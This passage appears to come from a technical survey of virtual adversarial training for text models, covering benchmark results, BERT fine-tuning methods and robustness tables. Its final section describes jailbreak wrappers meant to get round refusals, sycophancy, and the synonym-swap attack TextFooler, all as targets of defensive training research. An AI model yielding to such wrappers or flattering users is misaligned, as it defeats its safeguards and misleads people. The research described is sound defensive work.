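VAT lowered the error on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, using 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled examples. Random perturbations lowered it to 6.78%, and adversarial training on the labelled reviews lowered it to 6.21%.

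On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of much shorter review snippets, VAT raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suggest that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the few, short labelled examples. The unlabelled text also came from a different source, Amazon reviews, which may have raised the error further. Adding adversarial training on the labelled snippets lowered the error to 16.6%.

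VAT also changed the word embeddings. Before training with VAT, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words fit into the same sentences. Afterwards, it was the 21st nearest. A text network can therefore become smoother partly by moving the embeddings of words with different meanings apart, which an image network cannot do because its input pixels are fixed.

### Why an embedding perturbation need not match a word

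The vocabulary is a finite set of points in embedding space, with empty space between them. On IMDB, each word embedding has 256 coordinates and a typical length of 16, and a perturbation radius of 5.0 worked well. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, moves each word by only 0.32.

Even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word's embedding, it would probably not reach another word's embedding. After training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of about 0.16, which is a straight-line distance of about 9 for two embeddings of typical length. Replacing "great" with that neighbour would therefore move the review outside the ball.

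Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow say they do not intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not match any word and an attacker presumably cannot change the embeddings directly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless lists VAT among the defences for text.

Attackers usually change the text itself. TextFooler, one of the attacks in the survey, finds the words that matter most to a prediction and replaces them with synonyms until the predicted class changes. To test whether VAT helps against TextFooler, researchers would have to run the attack on a network trained with VAT.

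### Pretrained language models

Later work applied the same penalty to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words in a large body of text and is then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled dataset. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One is a VAT-style penalty that perturbs the embeddings within an L-infinity ball and measures the change in predictions by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The other keeps the predictions close to those of a model that uses a running average of earlier weights.

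The table gives percentage accuracy on three tasks. MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Fine-tuning | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| Both terms | 85.6 | 91.7 | 71.2 |
| Without the VAT-style penalty | 84.8 | 91.3 | 70.8 |
| Without the limit on updates | 85.4 | 91.6 | 71.2 |

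Removing the VAT-style penalty eliminates most of the small gain on MNLI but only 0.4 points of the 7.7-point gain on RTE. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two terms complement each other. On RTE, however, either term alone gives nearly all of the improvement, so their effects seem to overlap.

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), Liu, Cheng and colleagues moved the penalty into pretraining with a method called ALUM. They trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 85.8% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84.5% for standard BERT and 85.0% for a BERT trained for about as long as ALUM.

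VAT worked better than adversarial training here, even though every missing word has a known answer. Several words can often fill the same gap, so the recorded answer is a noisy label. VAT avoids this problem because it compares the model's prediction on the changed input with its prediction on the original input.

Both methods limit the change in each embedding coordinate to 0.00001. For a text of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with 768 coordinates each, the L2 distance is therefore at most 0.0028. By the small-radius formula, the penalty for one KL divergence can reach 0.02 nats only if the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is above about 5,000, compared with 4 in the logistic example. Either these models are extremely steep in some directions, or the penalty was tiny and some of the gains had another cause.

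Liu and colleagues also tested robustness with fixed collections of difficult examples. Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to passages in a question-answering test, and ANLI contains sentence pairs chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

| Model | SQuAD, F1 | Adversarial SQuAD, F1 | ANLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 47.4 |
| BERT, trained for longer | 89.6 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
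| ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 50.1 |

F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. ALUM's gain was larger on the misleading passages than on the ordinary ones, but its score was still 30 points lower on the misleading ones. Jiang and colleagues also report better results on ANLI.

These gains in accuracy on ordinary and difficult text do not establish resistance to word-level attacks, because nobody designed the examples to fool the newly trained models. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which such an attack cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%, but neither they nor Jiang and colleagues report testing their own models against one.

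Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings may keep the changes closer to the data manifold than perturbing the input itself. But a perturbed embedding usually matches no word, which is hard to reconcile with this suggestion if the manifold consists of real sentences.

### Altered prompts and activations

More recent work trains chatbots to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start from a plain prompt and add text that should not affect the answer, such as the user's own opinion or a wrapper meant to get round the model's refusals. One version of their method trains the model to give the altered prompt the response it gave to the plain one. The other trains the model so that its activations, the numbers its inner layers compute, match those for the plain prompt.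 They report that both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less easily swayed by the added text.

As in VAT, the target is the model's own behaviour on the clean input, so the method needs no labels. It also shares VAT's weakness that a wrong response to the clean prompt becomes the target for the altered prompt.

However, consistency training doesn't limit changes to a ball around the input or use gradients to search for the worst one. The designer chooses the kinds of text to add, so the method is closer to UDA, which trains on known image alterations. Unlike a perturbed embedding, the added text is something a user could type, but training may not protect the model against kinds of text that the designer left out.

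Latent adversarial training searches for the worst change of limited size to a network's activations. The search resembles VAT's, but it tries to raise the loss on a known correct output, so the method is a form of adversarial training. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses it to make models more robust to failures that their developers did not foresee. As with embeddings, a perturbed activation may not correspond to any text that a user could enter.
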